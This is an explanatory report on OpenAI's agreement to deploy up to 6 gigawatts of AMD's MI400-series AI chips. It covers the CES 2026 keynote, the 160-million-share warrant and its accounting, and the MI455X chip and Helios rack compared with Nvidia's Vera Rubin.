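# OpenAI as anchor customer for AMD's MI400 chips

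## OpenAI at AMD's CES 2026 keynote

On 5 January 2026 Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), gave the opening keynote of CES, the annual technology trade show in Las Vegas. She presented Helios, a server rack that joins 72 of AMD's new AI chips into one system, and held up one of those chips, the MI455X, for the first time. Greg Brockman, the president and co-founder of OpenAI, then joined her on stage for about eleven minutes, and they talked mostly about why OpenAI needs more computing power. Three months earlier OpenAI had agreed to deploy up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips, starting with the generation on display, and AMD had promised OpenAI up to 160 million AMD shares, depending on OpenAI's purchases and other conditions.

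The arrangement raises the questions of how much AMD gains and whether OpenAI becomes less dependent on Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

### The companies and their chips

OpenAI develops AI models and runs ChatGPT. AMD designs processors for personal computers, game consoles and data centers. According to AMD's *Form 10-K/A* (2026), an amended annual report, the company took in $34.6 billion in 2025. Its data center business, which includes server processors as well as Instinct AI chips, accounted for $16.6 billion of that.

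An AI chip of this sort is a GPU, or accelerator, a processor that does many calculations in parallel. An AI model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, and using it means repeatedly multiplying big grids of numbers. The chip can only work as fast as data reaches it, so, according to Digital Today, AI chips also need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory stacked beside the processor.

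These chips are used for training, which builds a model from data, and inference, which runs the finished model to answer users. The need for training grows as developers attempt larger models, while the need for inference grows with the number of users and the amount of work each one requests. That is why inference took up so much of the conversation between Su and Brockman.

OpenAI's agreement with AMD covers 6 gigawatts of chips, meaning enough chips and supporting equipment to draw 6 billion watts of electricity. The industry sizes its largest chip deals in gigawatts. The unit suits a long contract because the buyer has to find sites and power well in advance, while nobody can fix the number of chips when some of the designs do not exist yet. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a January 2026 estimate by the research organization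 Epoch AI that the AI chips in its worldwide count needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes.

Gigawatts give only a rough estimate of the number of chips. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ (2025) equated the 6 gigawatts with "hundreds of thousands" of AMD chips, which would mean at least 6 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment. If the actual figure per chip is lower, the total would be more than a million chips.

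Nvidia was far ahead of AMD in this market at the time of the keynote. NVIDIA (2026) reported data center revenue of $62.3 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 January 2026, nearly four times AMD's data center revenue for all of 2025. Republic World's *CES 2026* (2026) carried a Reuters story in which analysts called the OpenAI deal unlikely to dent Nvidia's dominance, because Nvidia was still selling every AI chip it could make. While supply is that short, a customer can add AMD chips and still buy all the Nvidia chips it can get.

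### What Su and Brockman said

Su built the keynote around a shortage of computing capacity. In Rev's transcript, *AMD at CES 2026* (2026), Su said that the world's AI computing capacity had grown from about one zettaflop (a billion trillion calculations per second) in 2022 to more than a hundred in 2025, and argued that it would have to grow another hundredfold over the next five years. Su also said that the computing needed to train the leading models had grown more than fourfold every year for a decade, and that the volume of tokens, the word fragments that models process and produce, had grown a hundredfold over two years.

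AMD's answer was the Helios rack on stage, which was double the usual width and weighed nearly 7,000 pounds. Su said it was "exactly on track to launch later this year." In its press release, AMD (2026) called the showing "an early look."

Brockman argued that AI would need more computing because people were moving from chatbots, which answer a question and stop, to agents, which carry out a task over many steps. An agent may work on a piece of software for minutes or hours, and Brockman expected days before long. One developer might have ten such jobs running at once. Brockman also described having a GPU working in the background for every person in the world, which would take billions of GPUs, and said that "no one has a plan to build that kind of scale."

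Several of the examples came from medicine. Brockman said doctors had sent a colleague's husband home after diagnosing a pulled muscle. ChatGPT advised the couple to return to the emergency room, where doctors found blood clots in his leg and lungs. Stories like this suggest why people might want the service, but they are little help in estimating how many chips it needs.

Su also asked Brockman a question sceptics raise, whether the demand for all this computing is really there. Brockman replied that OpenAI had tripled its computing every year for the past couple of years and had tripled its revenue as well. He said that every new feature or model set off "a big fight internally over compute," and that OpenAI had to hold products back because it didn't have enough. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI could use more chips, but weaker evidence that the chips would pay for themselves.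 Revenue and computing would rise together if more chips brought in more customers, but also if growing income and investment let OpenAI buy more chips. Later in 2026, Brockman told a conference audience that there would not be enough computing in the world to satisfy demand, Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* reported.

The exchange touched on AMD's hardware only briefly. Su said that much of the MI455X and Helios came out of feedback between the two companies' engineers, and asked how OpenAI would use the chip. Brockman answered in general terms, without naming a quantity, data center or delivery date. A system has to respond quickly (low latency) when a person is waiting, but the total amount of work it does (throughput) matters more when agents run unattended in the background. These needs favor different chip designs, and Brockman said that OpenAI would want hardware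 tuned to its applications.

### What the press added

Reuters' *AMD unveils new AI chips at CES event in Las Vegas* reported that the October deal would add billions of dollars to AMD's annual revenue and that the first MI400 series chips would be deployed in 2026. The Decoder's *AMD unveils AI accelerators and laptop chips at CES 2026* (2026) was slightly more cautious, writing that the deal "should bring" billions and that AMD expected the first chips to ship that year.

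Both facts predate the keynote, and neither came from Brockman. AMD executives spoke of tens of billions of dollars a year in October 2025, according to RTÉ. In the joint announcement of the deal, OpenAI (2025) said deployment of the first gigawatt would start in the second half of 2026.

The coverage also conflated launch, shipment and deployment, which can be months apart. A company launches a chip when it formally puts it on the market and ships it when finished units leave for customers. The customer deploys it when the racks are running in a data center. Su promised a launch. Before the keynote began, ServeTheHome's *AMD CES 2026 Keynote Live Coverage* (2026) remarked that chipmakers may well announce or launch data center hardware before it ships in volume. AMD lists 23 July 2026 as the launch date of the MI455X, which is consistent with the date Su gave but doesn't show when OpenAI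 received the chips.

### How much the endorsement was worth

Brockman's appearance showed that OpenAI was willing to back AMD's chips in front of investors and other possible buyers. That public support has some value in itself for AMD, which is trying to win customers from Nvidia.

OpenAI also endorsed the chips of AMD's competitor Nvidia, which had presented Rubin, its own next generation of AI chips, earlier the same day. NVIDIA (2026) listed OpenAI among the expected users and quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that Rubin "helps us keep scaling this progress." OpenAI was short of computing power and had reason to be friendly to every supplier. It also had a financial interest in AMD's success, since some of the promised shares depend on AMD's share price. According to AMD, none of the shares had vested, or become available to OpenAI, by 27 December 2025.

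Amit Jain, the chief executive of Luma AI, which makes video-generation models, said that about 60% of Luma's inference ran on AMD chips and that Luma would expand the partnership roughly tenfold in 2026. Brockman gave no such figure for OpenAI. Jain also said that most workloads now run on AMD chips without extra engineering. A reporter wrote in Tom's Hardware's *AMD's CES 2026 Keynote Liveblog* (2026) that this was "certainly not what I've heard" about AMD's software, but acknowledged that it had improved massively in recent months.

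Su forecast that the new chip would deliver up to ten times the performance of its predecessor. No customer was yet running Helios at scale, and showing a rack on stage could not confirm the forecast. In the cautionary statement under its release, AMD warned that it might fail to introduce products on time and with the expected performance, or lose a significant customer.

### MI400, MI450 and MI455X

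The names of the chips cause a good deal of confusion, partly because AMD uses several of them side by side.

| Name | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| MI400 series | AMD's 2026 family of AI chips as a whole |
| MI455X | The member of the family that goes into the Helios rack |
| MI440X | A version for eight-chip servers in companies' existing data centers |
| MI430X | A version for scientific supercomputers and national AI projects |
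| MI450 series | The name in AMD's contracts and accounts for the chips with which the OpenAI deal begins |

Within the MI400 family, the MI455X and MI440X specialize in the low-precision calculations that suffice for most AI work, while the MI430X also handles the high-precision calculations that scientific simulation requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD touts Instinct MI430X, MI440X, and MI455X AI accelerators*.

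None of the three chips that Su presented is called MI450, a name that seems to be left over from an earlier plan. Before CES, Tom's Hardware's *AMD to split flagship AI GPUs into specialized lineups* had reported, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, that AMD would sell an "MI450X" for AI alongside the MI430X. The October agreement with OpenAI and AMD's *Form 10-K* for 2025 both use "MI450 series." At the keynote, Brockman showed a slide made by ChatGPT that compared the "MI450" with AMD's older chips, as ServeTheHome recorded.

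For OpenAI's purchases, "MI450" and "MI455X" refer to the same chips in practice. In July 2026, AMD (2026) described the arrival of Helios racks, which contain MI455X chips, as the first phase of the 6-gigawatt deployment, and the contract assigns that phase to the MI450 series. But in the shareholder letter that opens AMD's *2025 Annual Report*, Su wrote that Meta would receive a "custom MI450-based" GPU, so the MI450 label covers more than the standard MI455X.

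The term "MI400" is too broad for a different reason. AMD could truthfully report that the MI400 series was shipping if it had sent MI430X chips to a government laboratory and no chips to OpenAI.

### Earlier work between OpenAI and AMD

OpenAI was already an AMD customer. The companies' collaboration began with the MI300X, which AMD introduced in 2023, and continued with the MI350 series, which followed in June 2025. OpenAI made only limited use of either. Much of the joint work was preparation. AMD says the two companies' engineers worked on software, networking and large-scale deployment for the MI355X, the MI350-series chip that preceded the MI455X.

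Altman had publicly endorsed AMD before Brockman did. In June 2025, he appeared at an AMD event in San Jose where Su announced that the MI400 series would form the basis of Helios. Altman said that OpenAI would adopt AMD's latest chips, as Cherney and Nellis (2025) reported for Reuters. AMD's shares fell about 2% that day. OpenAI signed a purchase agreement four months later.

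## What OpenAI agreed to buy and the shares AMD promised in return

OpenAI and AMD signed their purchase agreement on 5 October 2025 and announced it the next day. AMD also issued OpenAI a warrant as part of the deal, giving it the right to buy new AMD shares at a fixed price once certain conditions are met. The companies have not published the purchase agreement, so the public terms come mostly from AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a report that US-listed companies file after major events, and from the text of the warrant attached to it.

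### How much OpenAI has to buy

The 6 gigawatts in the headlines are a maximum. According to the 8-K, OpenAI made a "binding commitment" to buy the first gigawatt of MI450 chips. AMD reported no such commitment for the other five. In its quarterly report for the second quarter of 2026, AMD wrote that OpenAI "intends to deploy up to 6 gigawatts."

AMD was less careful in publicizing its results for the third quarter of 2025, where it described itself as OpenAI's "core preferred partner to deploy 6 gigawatts," without the words "up to." An investor could have read that as an order for 6 gigawatts, when only 1 gigawatt was binding.

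The strength of even the first-gigawatt commitment is unclear because the purchase agreement, which would set the price, delivery schedule and penalty for backing out, is unpublished. The commitment would be much weaker if OpenAI could cancel for a small fee than if it had to pay for the chips regardless.

The binding gigawatt must be MI450 chips, but the remaining purchases can come from any generation of AMD's Instinct line, so AMD calls the deal a "multi-generation agreement." Under the public terms, OpenAI could take the first gigawatt, see how the chips perform, and buy no more. It would then lose its claim to the shares that depend on later purchases.

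AMD expected deployment of the first gigawatt to begin in the second half of 2026, but gave no date for OpenAI to complete it. The only firm deadline in the public documents is the warrant's expiry on 5 October 2030. To earn every share, OpenAI has to reach 6 gigawatts before then, an average of about 1.4 gigawatts a year from mid-2026.

Chips bought by OpenAI's affiliates, or by "Authorized Purchasers," third parties that buy on its behalf, also count toward the AMD shares OpenAI can earn. A cloud company could therefore pay for the chips, install them in its own data center and rent the computing power to OpenAI, and OpenAI would still make progress toward the shares. This suits OpenAI, which rents much of its computing power. AMD has not named any authorized purchasers. Oracle planned to install 50,000 MI450 chips starting in the third quarter of 2026, but those would count only if Oracle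 were buying them for OpenAI under the agreement.

Under AMD's wording, the first portion of shares depends on the delivery of one gigawatt of chips, so racks still in a warehouse might qualify. The undisclosed technical conditions could require more than delivery. AMD also hasn't explained how the two companies count a gigawatt. They could count only the chips' rated power or include networking, cooling and other equipment. Each gigawatt would require more chips under the first method.

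### What AMD redacted

AMD attached six exhibits to the warrant and replaced all their contents with asterisks. Some are routine, such as the form OpenAI has to fill in to claim its shares. Another lists "restricted persons," to whom OpenAI may not knowingly sell the shares without AMD's consent.

The vesting schedule and the exercise conditions are the two most important exhibits. A warrant vests in portions called tranches, and the schedule would show how many tranches there are, how many shares each contains, and which purchases and share prices make them vest. The exercise conditions are further requirements for exercising a tranche after it has vested.

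AMD and OpenAI agreed to keep the terms confidential except where the law requires disclosure. OpenAI has the right to comment on such disclosures in advance, but AMD has the final say.

### How the warrant works

A warrant is like a stock option, except that the company creates new shares when the holder uses it. OpenAI's warrant covers 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, so OpenAI would pay almost nothing for them. One cent is the stock's par value, a nominal minimum unrelated to its market price. AMD offered the warrant to win OpenAI's business, and the text of the warrant calls it a "material inducement" for OpenAI to sign the purchase agreement and an incentive to make substantial purchases.

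For each tranche, OpenAI has to get past several hurdles:

1. OpenAI, its affiliates or its authorized purchasers buy enough AMD chips. The first tranche requires delivery of the first gigawatt of MI450 chips, and the full 160 million shares require purchases of 6 gigawatts.
2. AMD's share price reaches a target. The targets rise from tranche to tranche, up to $600 for the last one. AMD's stock also has to pass separate "performance thresholds."
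3. The tranche vests, but OpenAI cannot use it yet. It first has to satisfy "certain other technical and commercial conditions."
4. OpenAI exercises the warrant, and AMD issues the shares.

OpenAI therefore does not own the shares in a vested tranche until AMD issues them. Before then, it cannot vote them at AMD's shareholder meetings and receives no dividends on them.

AMD has not disclosed what the performance thresholds in OpenAI's warrant measure. They might compare AMD's stock with a market index, for instance, or require a certain return over time. AMD mentions no such thresholds for the similar warrant it gave Meta in February 2026.

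| Condition | What AMD has disclosed | What remains secret |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | One delivered gigawatt for the first tranche, 6 gigawatts for all the shares | The number and size of the tranches, and the steps in between |
| AMD's share price | Targets that rise to $600 | The lower targets, and how long the price has to stay at each |
| Stock performance | Thresholds exist | What they measure |
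| Technical and commercial conditions | OpenAI has to satisfy them before exercising | What they are |

No public document explains how AMD's stock meets a price target. The shares might only need to close at $600 on a single day, or their average price might have to stay there for weeks. It is also unclear whether a target counts if the stock reaches it before OpenAI has bought the corresponding chips and then falls.

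The warrant has two rules for averaging AMD's share price, but both serve other purposes. One averages the price over the ten trading days before a dividend or similar payout, to adjust the number of shares so that OpenAI doesn't lose out. The other averages it over the five trading days before OpenAI exercises the warrant, and applies if OpenAI chooses to pay in shares instead of cash.

In that case, called a cashless exercise, OpenAI gives up a few of the shares it is entitled to. The formula is

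X = Y × (A − B) / A

where X is the number of shares OpenAI receives, Y the number it exercises, A the average market price and B the exercise price of one cent. With all 160 million shares and a price of $484, OpenAI would give up about 3,300 shares and receive the other 159,996,694. The exercise price is so low that the choice between cash and shares hardly matters.

AMD then has five business days to issue the shares. If OpenAI needs clearance from antitrust authorities, which can review large purchases of stock, the five days start when it gets clearance.

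The warrant expires at 5 p.m. Eastern time on 5 October 2030. OpenAI then loses any tranche that hasn't vested or that has vested but still has unmet conditions. It still receives any shares it could have claimed but hadn't, because the warrant is exercised for them automatically. The same rules apply if AMD ends the purchase agreement early "for cause," which normally means that the other side has broken it. OpenAI could therefore lose shares because of a late delivery, even if the delay was AMD's fault, unless the secret schedule provides for that.

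#### Selling the shares

OpenAI needs AMD's consent to transfer the warrant outside its own corporate group, with one exception. US law puts special restrictions on companies that count as investment companies because of the securities they hold, and a stake in AMD worth tens of billions of dollars could conceivably push OpenAI toward that category. If OpenAI's lawyers cannot rule this out, OpenAI may transfer the warrant or the shares to institutional investors, including its own shareholders, but not to AMD's competitors.

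The shares themselves are much easier to sell. OpenAI can sell them on the open market, subject to securities law, without checking who the buyer is. It has to give AMD at least five business days' notice before a private transfer of 10 million shares or more. AMD also agreed to register the shares with the US securities regulator, on request, for public sales worth at least $100 million. OpenAI can demand up to three such sales through investment banks, at most one in any twelve months.

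OpenAI could therefore sell a tranche soon after receiving it, and the public terms do not require it to keep any AMD shares while it buys the next gigawatt. That makes the warrant more useful to a company with large bills to pay, but it also means that only the tranches OpenAI has yet to receive tie it to AMD for the long term.

### What the shares are worth

OpenAI would pay $1.6 million to exercise the whole warrant, which covers 160 million AMD shares. AMD closed at about $484 a share on 3 November 2026, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). At that price, the 160 million shares were worth about $77.4 billion.

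The 160 million shares were worth about $26 billion at AMD's closing price of about $165 on 3 October 2025, the last trading day before the companies signed. By November 2026 their value had almost tripled. Scott (2026), in *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion*, put OpenAI's and Meta's potential holdings at roughly $72.6 billion each on 24 November, which implies a share price of about $454.

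These sums are the market value of the shares, not of the warrant. The warrant was worth less than $26 billion at signing and less than $77 billion in November 2026, because OpenAI might never meet the conditions. The last tranche required AMD's stock to reach $600, more than three and a half times its price at signing. At that price, the full 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion.

AMD had 1,632 million shares outstanding on 27 June 2026. If OpenAI received all 160 million new ones, its stake would be

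160 / (1,632 + 160) = 8.9%

The often-quoted 10% comes from dividing the 160 million shares promised to OpenAI by AMD's existing shares, without adding the new shares to the total. If Meta also received all its shares, OpenAI's stake would be even smaller, about 8.2%, and the two companies would together own about 16% of AMD.

AMD's other shareholders would bear the cost through dilution. Someone who owned 1% of AMD would own about 0.91% after OpenAI exercised the whole warrant.

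### The warrant as a discount on chips

For tax purposes, AMD and OpenAI agreed to treat the warrant as "a sales discount or allowance" on the chips. It works more like a rebate, because OpenAI or its authorized purchaser pays for the chips first and OpenAI may receive shares later.

The size of the rebate depends on the price of the chips, which AMD has not disclosed. Meta's agreement, which also covers up to 6 gigawatts, is a rough guide. It could be worth up to $100 billion (Chapman, 2026, *Meta signs AI chips deal that could go up to $100 billion*). The table uses $100 billion for OpenAI's purchases and, for comparison, shows the result if the chips cost 50% more.

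| AMD share price | Value of 160 million shares | Share of a $100 billion chip bill | Share of a $150 billion chip bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $165 (3 October 2025) | $26 billion | 26% | 18% |
| $454 (24 November 2026) | $73 billion | 73% | 48% |
| $484 (3 November 2026) | $77 billion | 77% | 52% |
| $600 (the highest target) | $96 billion | 96% | 64% |

The calculation assumes that OpenAI buys all 6 gigawatts, satisfies every condition and sells the shares at the price shown. It does not adjust for the years between paying for the chips and receiving the stock. OpenAI can earn the last tranche only if AMD's stock reaches $600, so the top row's 26% rebate on the full amount would require the stock to climb to $600 and then fall back to $165.

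At $625 a share, the stock would cover the entire assumed bill of $100 billion. AMD offered a number of shares rather than a dollar amount, and in October 2025 those shares were worth at most about a quarter of the bill. The rest of the discount came from the rise in AMD's share price.

The rebate on the first gigawatt, the only one OpenAI has to buy, is even harder to estimate. If AMD had divided the shares into six equal tranches, the first would contain about 27 million shares, worth almost $13 billion at $484 each, compared with an assumed chip bill of about $17 billion. But AMD may have put more of the shares into the later tranches to encourage further purchases, in which case the first would be worth less.

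#### Whether AMD gave away too much

AMD's company-wide gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, was 54% in the third quarter of 2026. If AMD earned the same margin on these chips, $100 billion in sales would leave it with $54 billion before research and other overheads. The shares it had promised OpenAI were worth $77 billion in early November, so on these numbers AMD's shareholders would give up more in stock than the company would earn from the chips.

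The case for AMD rests on the price targets, because AMD would issue the most shares only if its investors had done well. If AMD's stock went from $165 to $600, the 1,632 million existing shares would gain about $710 billion, and OpenAI's shares would be worth $96 billion. A shareholder might accept that exchange. If the stock stagnated, OpenAI would miss the higher targets and AMD would issue fewer shares.

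The weakness in this argument is that AMD's stock can rise for reasons unrelated to OpenAI. AMD attributed the growth of its data center business in the third quarter of 2026 to demand for its EPYC server processors as well as the launch of the MI450 chips. Nothing in the public terms would reduce the number of shares OpenAI receives if other products or customers drove up the price. If AMD's stock would have reached $600 without the deal, the warrant is only an expensive rebate. However, AMD's executives told Reuters at the signing that they expected the deal to help bring in more than $100 billion over four years from OpenAI and other customers, RTÉ reported.

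The targets also affect how much incentive the warrant gives OpenAI to buy. When AMD's stock is well above the next target, buying another gigawatt of chips may bring OpenAI billions of dollars in shares. But when the stock is far below it, OpenAI has to judge the chips mostly on price and performance, though it might still get the shares if the stock recovers later.

### The charge in AMD's accounts

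The warrants did not affect AMD's accounts until the third quarter of 2026, when the company began shipping MI450 chips. AMD then recorded a non-cash charge of $1,097 million for the OpenAI and Meta warrants together (Colliander, 2026, *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*, citing AMD's quarterly report).

Alta Densidad's *AMD ofrece acciones a OpenAI y Meta para asegurar las ventas* (2026) gave a slightly lower figure of $1,070 million. The $1,097 million figure fits AMD's other numbers better. AMD put the charge at 66 cents a share, and its net income and earnings per share imply about 1,663 million shares, which together give almost exactly that total.

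#### Where the charge falls

The charge seems to be recorded below operating income, the profit from ordinary business before interest, investment gains and taxes, based on the quarterly results in 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026), a Chinese news report.

AMD's three business segments made operating profits of $2,882 million, $573 million and $453 million, a total of $3,908 million, while the company as a whole reported $2,832 million. The $1,076 million difference consists of costs that AMD doesn't assign to a segment, mostly employee stock awards and the declining value of assets from past acquisitions. These costs were $1,081 million in the previous quarter, when there was no warrant charge. Adding a charge of $1,097 million would have roughly doubled them.

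AMD most likely recorded the charge in "other income (expense), net," a line below operating income that it also uses for gains and losses on investments. If AMD had deducted the charge from the data center segment's profit, its adjusted operating income, which leaves out unusual items, would have been more than $1 billion above the total for the segments, but it was only $15 million above.

Because of this placement, the $1,097 million charge did not reduce AMD's reported revenue, gross margin or operating profit. It did reduce net income, which was $2,428 million, or $1.46 a share. AMD's adjusted earnings were $2.09 a share. The 63-cent gap is slightly smaller than the charge per share, even though the adjusted figure also excludes other large costs. AMD must therefore have excluded some gains, or made tax adjustments, that lowered the adjusted figure.

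#### Why the charge grows with the share price

AMD said in its second-quarter report that it would classify the warrants as liabilities, or amounts it owes, until they met certain conditions for treatment as equity. The size of the liability changes with AMD's share price, and AMD has to record any increase as a cost.

If OpenAI had bought enough chips for AMD to count a tenth of the warrant, or 16 million shares, as earned, a $100 rise in AMD's share price could increase the liability by up to $1.6 billion. AMD would report that increase as a loss, while a fall in the share price would produce a gain. Once the warrant qualifies as equity, AMD can normally stop revaluing it.

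US accounting rules generally separate the original value of such shares from later changes in their price. As the customer buys, the company deducts the shares' value on the day of the grant from its revenue, as it would a discount. Any later increase in their value appears elsewhere in the income statement. International Business Times called the charge a "warrant revaluation", which fits the treatment of later increases. Under the same rules, the warrants' original value should also reduce the revenue AMD reports from its MI450 sales.

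AMD recorded the charge even though neither customer had earned any shares. Companies usually spread the cost of a warrant like this over the purchases that earn the shares, rather than waiting for them to vest. International Business Times put the market value of all 320 million shares in the two warrants at about $155 billion, and the charge was less than 1% of that.

### Whether any shares have vested

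No part of either warrant had vested by 26 September 2026, the end of AMD's third quarter. There was no public sign by early December that this had changed.

AMD's share price had passed the highest target in OpenAI's warrant. Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares* (2026) reported on 7 October that the stock had recently risen above $600 and that the company's market value had passed $1 trillion. With 1,632 million shares, a market value of $1 trillion is about $613 a share.

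The stock then fell by almost 11% on 30 October, to $504.80, and closed at $466.84 on the next trading day, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026). The autumn rise may have met the final price target if the rule requires only one close above $600, but it probably fell short if the rule requires an average over a month or more.

In either case, OpenAI could not have claimed the last tranche, because that also requires purchases of 6 gigawatts, and AMD had only just started shipping chips for the first gigawatt. Even after the rise, AMD still had to deliver that full gigawatt before the first tranche could vest. The price target for the first tranche is secret, but AMD says the targets "escalate" to $600, which implies that this one is lower. Unless it is close to $600 or the performance thresholds are unusually strict, the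 first tranche now depends mainly on how quickly AMD can deliver the chips.

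## The chips, racks and software in the deal

OpenAI's first gigawatt consists of Helios racks. To replace Nvidia's systems, the racks have to run OpenAI's models about as well for the same money and electricity, and OpenAI's software has to work on them. The hardware looks competitive based on AMD's specifications. The software and the rack's reliability are harder to judge, partly because AMD had never built a system of this kind.

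### The MI455X chip

The MI455X is a package of many smaller pieces of silicon, called dies. Eight compute dies do the arithmetic. They are arranged in two groups of four, and each group is stacked on a larger die that stores frequently used data and passes it around, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*. The package also has two dies for outside connections and twelve stacks of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory. This design lets AMD use far more silicon than would fit on a single die.

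In its white paper on the chip's design, AMD gave a peak speed of 40 petaflops, or 40 million billion calculations per second, for FP4, a format that stores each number in 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the chip groups numbers into blocks of 16 or 32 that share a scale factor. The peak falls to 20 petaflops with 8-bit numbers (FP8) and to 5 petaflops with 16-bit numbers, so a claim about an AI chip's speed means little without the number format. Lower precision saves time and memory but can make a model less accurate.

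The MI455X has 432 GB of memory and can read it at up to 23.3 terabytes per second (TB/s). Its predecessor, the MI355X, had 288 GB and 8 TB/s. Nvidia's Rubin chip also has 288 GB, at up to 22 TB/s.

Rubin comes so close in bandwidth with only eight memory stacks because Nvidia runs each connection about 40% faster. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) wrote in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, a July analysis for SemiAnalysis, that Nvidia had raised its target to catch up with AMD. Memory makers struggled to meet the new specification, which delayed Rubin, but they had solved the problem by July.

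Earlier versions of AMD's design included up to a terabyte of slower, cheaper memory beside each MI455X. AMD has since removed it, probably because of the memory shortage, according to Shan and colleagues.

### How Helios joins 72 chips

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers divide it among several, which have to exchange intermediate results for every token. If the connections are slow, the chips sit idle. AMD's previous systems joined eight chips closely enough to share memory, and Helios joins 72, according to Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Instinct MI455X* (2026).

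The rack contains 18 compute trays, each with four MI455X chips and one ordinary server processor, and six trays with two network switches each. Every MI455X has three links to each of the 12 switches, so data can travel between any two chips through a single switch. Each link carries 400 gigabits per second in each direction, which gives each chip

36 × 400 Gbit/s = 14.4 Tbit/s = 1.8 TB/s

in each direction, or 3.6 TB/s if you count both. The MI355X managed 1.07 TB/s. For the whole rack, the total is about 260 TB/s. Even so, a chip can read its own memory more than six times as fast as it can exchange data with its neighbors, so it still matters which parts of a model go on which chip.

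Shan and colleagues found that this network is one of the rack's weak points. The copper path between chip and switch weakens signals so much that up to 85% of the links need retimers, small chips that clean up a signal and send it on. Each rack needs more than 550 of them, while Nvidia's equivalent wiring needs none. The retimers add cost, draw power and need tedious tuning during assembly.

The compute trays also use a type of internal cable that caused manufacturing trouble in Nvidia's previous racks. Nvidia removed those cables from Vera Rubin, its 2026 rack, too late for AMD to copy the change in Helios. In July, Shan and colleagues reported that AMD was having reliability problems as it increased production. These problems are fixable, but they affect how soon OpenAI can count on the racks.

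AMD also buys the switches from Broadcom, while Nvidia designs its own. Broadcom was the only company selling a suitable switch, so AMD's use of open networking standards doesn't yet give it a choice of suppliers for this part.

Separate network cards connect each rack to others. With three cards per chip, a rack can exchange 43 TB/s with other racks, about a sixth of its internal bandwidth. These links matter most for training, which can occupy many racks. AMD says the rest of a rack can keep running if a compute tray fails, but the affected job may have to restart from its last saved state.

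### A worked example of inference

AMD used Kimi 2.6, a model with one trillion parameters, in some of the material for its July 2026 launch event. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that make up the model. If each takes 4 bits, or half a byte, the weights need

1,000,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 500 GB

plus a few percent for the scale factors. That is too much for one MI455X. Two have 864 GB between them, which leaves 364 GB for the KV cache, where the system keeps intermediate results from each conversation so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the conversations and the number of users.

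Two Rubin chips could hold the same weights but would have only 76 GB left for conversations, about a fifth as much. On a full rack, the weights take up very little of the memory, so AMD's advantage in remaining space shrinks to about 50%. AMD's extra memory per chip therefore helps most when an operator wants to run a model on as few chips as possible.

Memory bandwidth limits how fast the system can generate answers. If the model uses all its weights for each token, the system has to read 500 GB from memory every time. Dividing that amount by the bandwidth gives the shortest possible time per token, and so the highest speed for a single user.

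| System | Memory | Time to read the weights once | Maximum tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One MI455X | 432 GB | 21 milliseconds | The model doesn't fit |
| Two MI455X chips | 864 GB | 11 milliseconds | 93 |
| Eight MI355X chips | 2.3 TB | 8 milliseconds | 128 |
| Helios (72 MI455X chips) | 31.1 TB | 0.3 milliseconds | about 3,400 |

Actual speeds would be well below the last figure because the chips also need time to calculate and exchange results. But many large models are "mixtures of experts," which use only some of their weights for each token, so the chips have less to read.

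Operators usually share a rack among many users. The chips read the weights once to produce a token for each user, so total output grows with the number of users until the KV cache fills the memory or the processors can't keep up. An operator with more memory can therefore serve more people at a time.

For the fastest answers, AMD plans to combine the Helios rack with chips from Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer. A Cerebras chip can read its memory at 21,000 TB/s but has only 44 GB of it, so the model in the example would need at least twelve chips. The two companies modeled a combined system and estimated that it would produce up to five times as many tokens per kilowatt as Cerebras chips alone.

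### Cooling and power

The chips are liquid-cooled, so a data center built only for air cooling would need new plumbing before it could install Helios. Each compute tray plugs into the cooling system and a 50-volt power supply at the back of the rack.

AMD's white paper doesn't give the rack's power consumption. The technology news site AlgeriaTech put it at almost 245 kilowatts, with each GPU drawing more than 2 kilowatts. That is plausible, since 72 such GPUs would use at least 144 kilowatts before the processors, switches and other equipment. If the figure is right, a gigawatt would power

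1,000,000 kW / 245 kW ≈ 4,100 racks

or about 294,000 MI455X chips. The number would be lower if the gigawatt also had to cover the building's cooling. Six gigawatts at the same rate would mean almost 1.8 million chips, so the "hundreds of thousands" reported when the companies announced the deal fits the first gigawatt better than all six. Later generations may draw more power per chip, though.

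### Helios compared with Vera Rubin

Nvidia's rack from the same year, the Vera Rubin NVL72, also connects 72 chips. The table combines figures from Tom's Hardware with the percentage leads AMD (2026) presented at the July launch. Nvidia's figures for compute and the network between racks are calculated from those percentages.

| Per rack | Helios | Vera Rubin | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
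| Memory | 31.1 TB | 20.7 TB | Makers' specifications |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,700 TB/s | 1,600 TB/s | Makers' specifications |
| Peak FP4 compute | 2.9 exaflops | 2.5 exaflops | Makers' specifications |
| Peak FP8 compute | 1.4 exaflops | 1.3 exaflops | Makers' specifications |
| Internal network | 260 TB/s | 260 TB/s | Makers' specifications |
| Network between racks | 43 TB/s | 29 TB/s | Makers' specifications |
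| Power | About 245 kW | Not in AMD's comparison | Press report |

None of these figures is an independent measurement. By these figures, Helios has a large lead in memory capacity, a small one in computing speed and hardly any in bandwidth. Its lead in the network between racks depends on fitting a third network card for each chip. With two cards per chip, which Shan and colleagues describe as the basic configuration, Helios would also have 29 TB/s.

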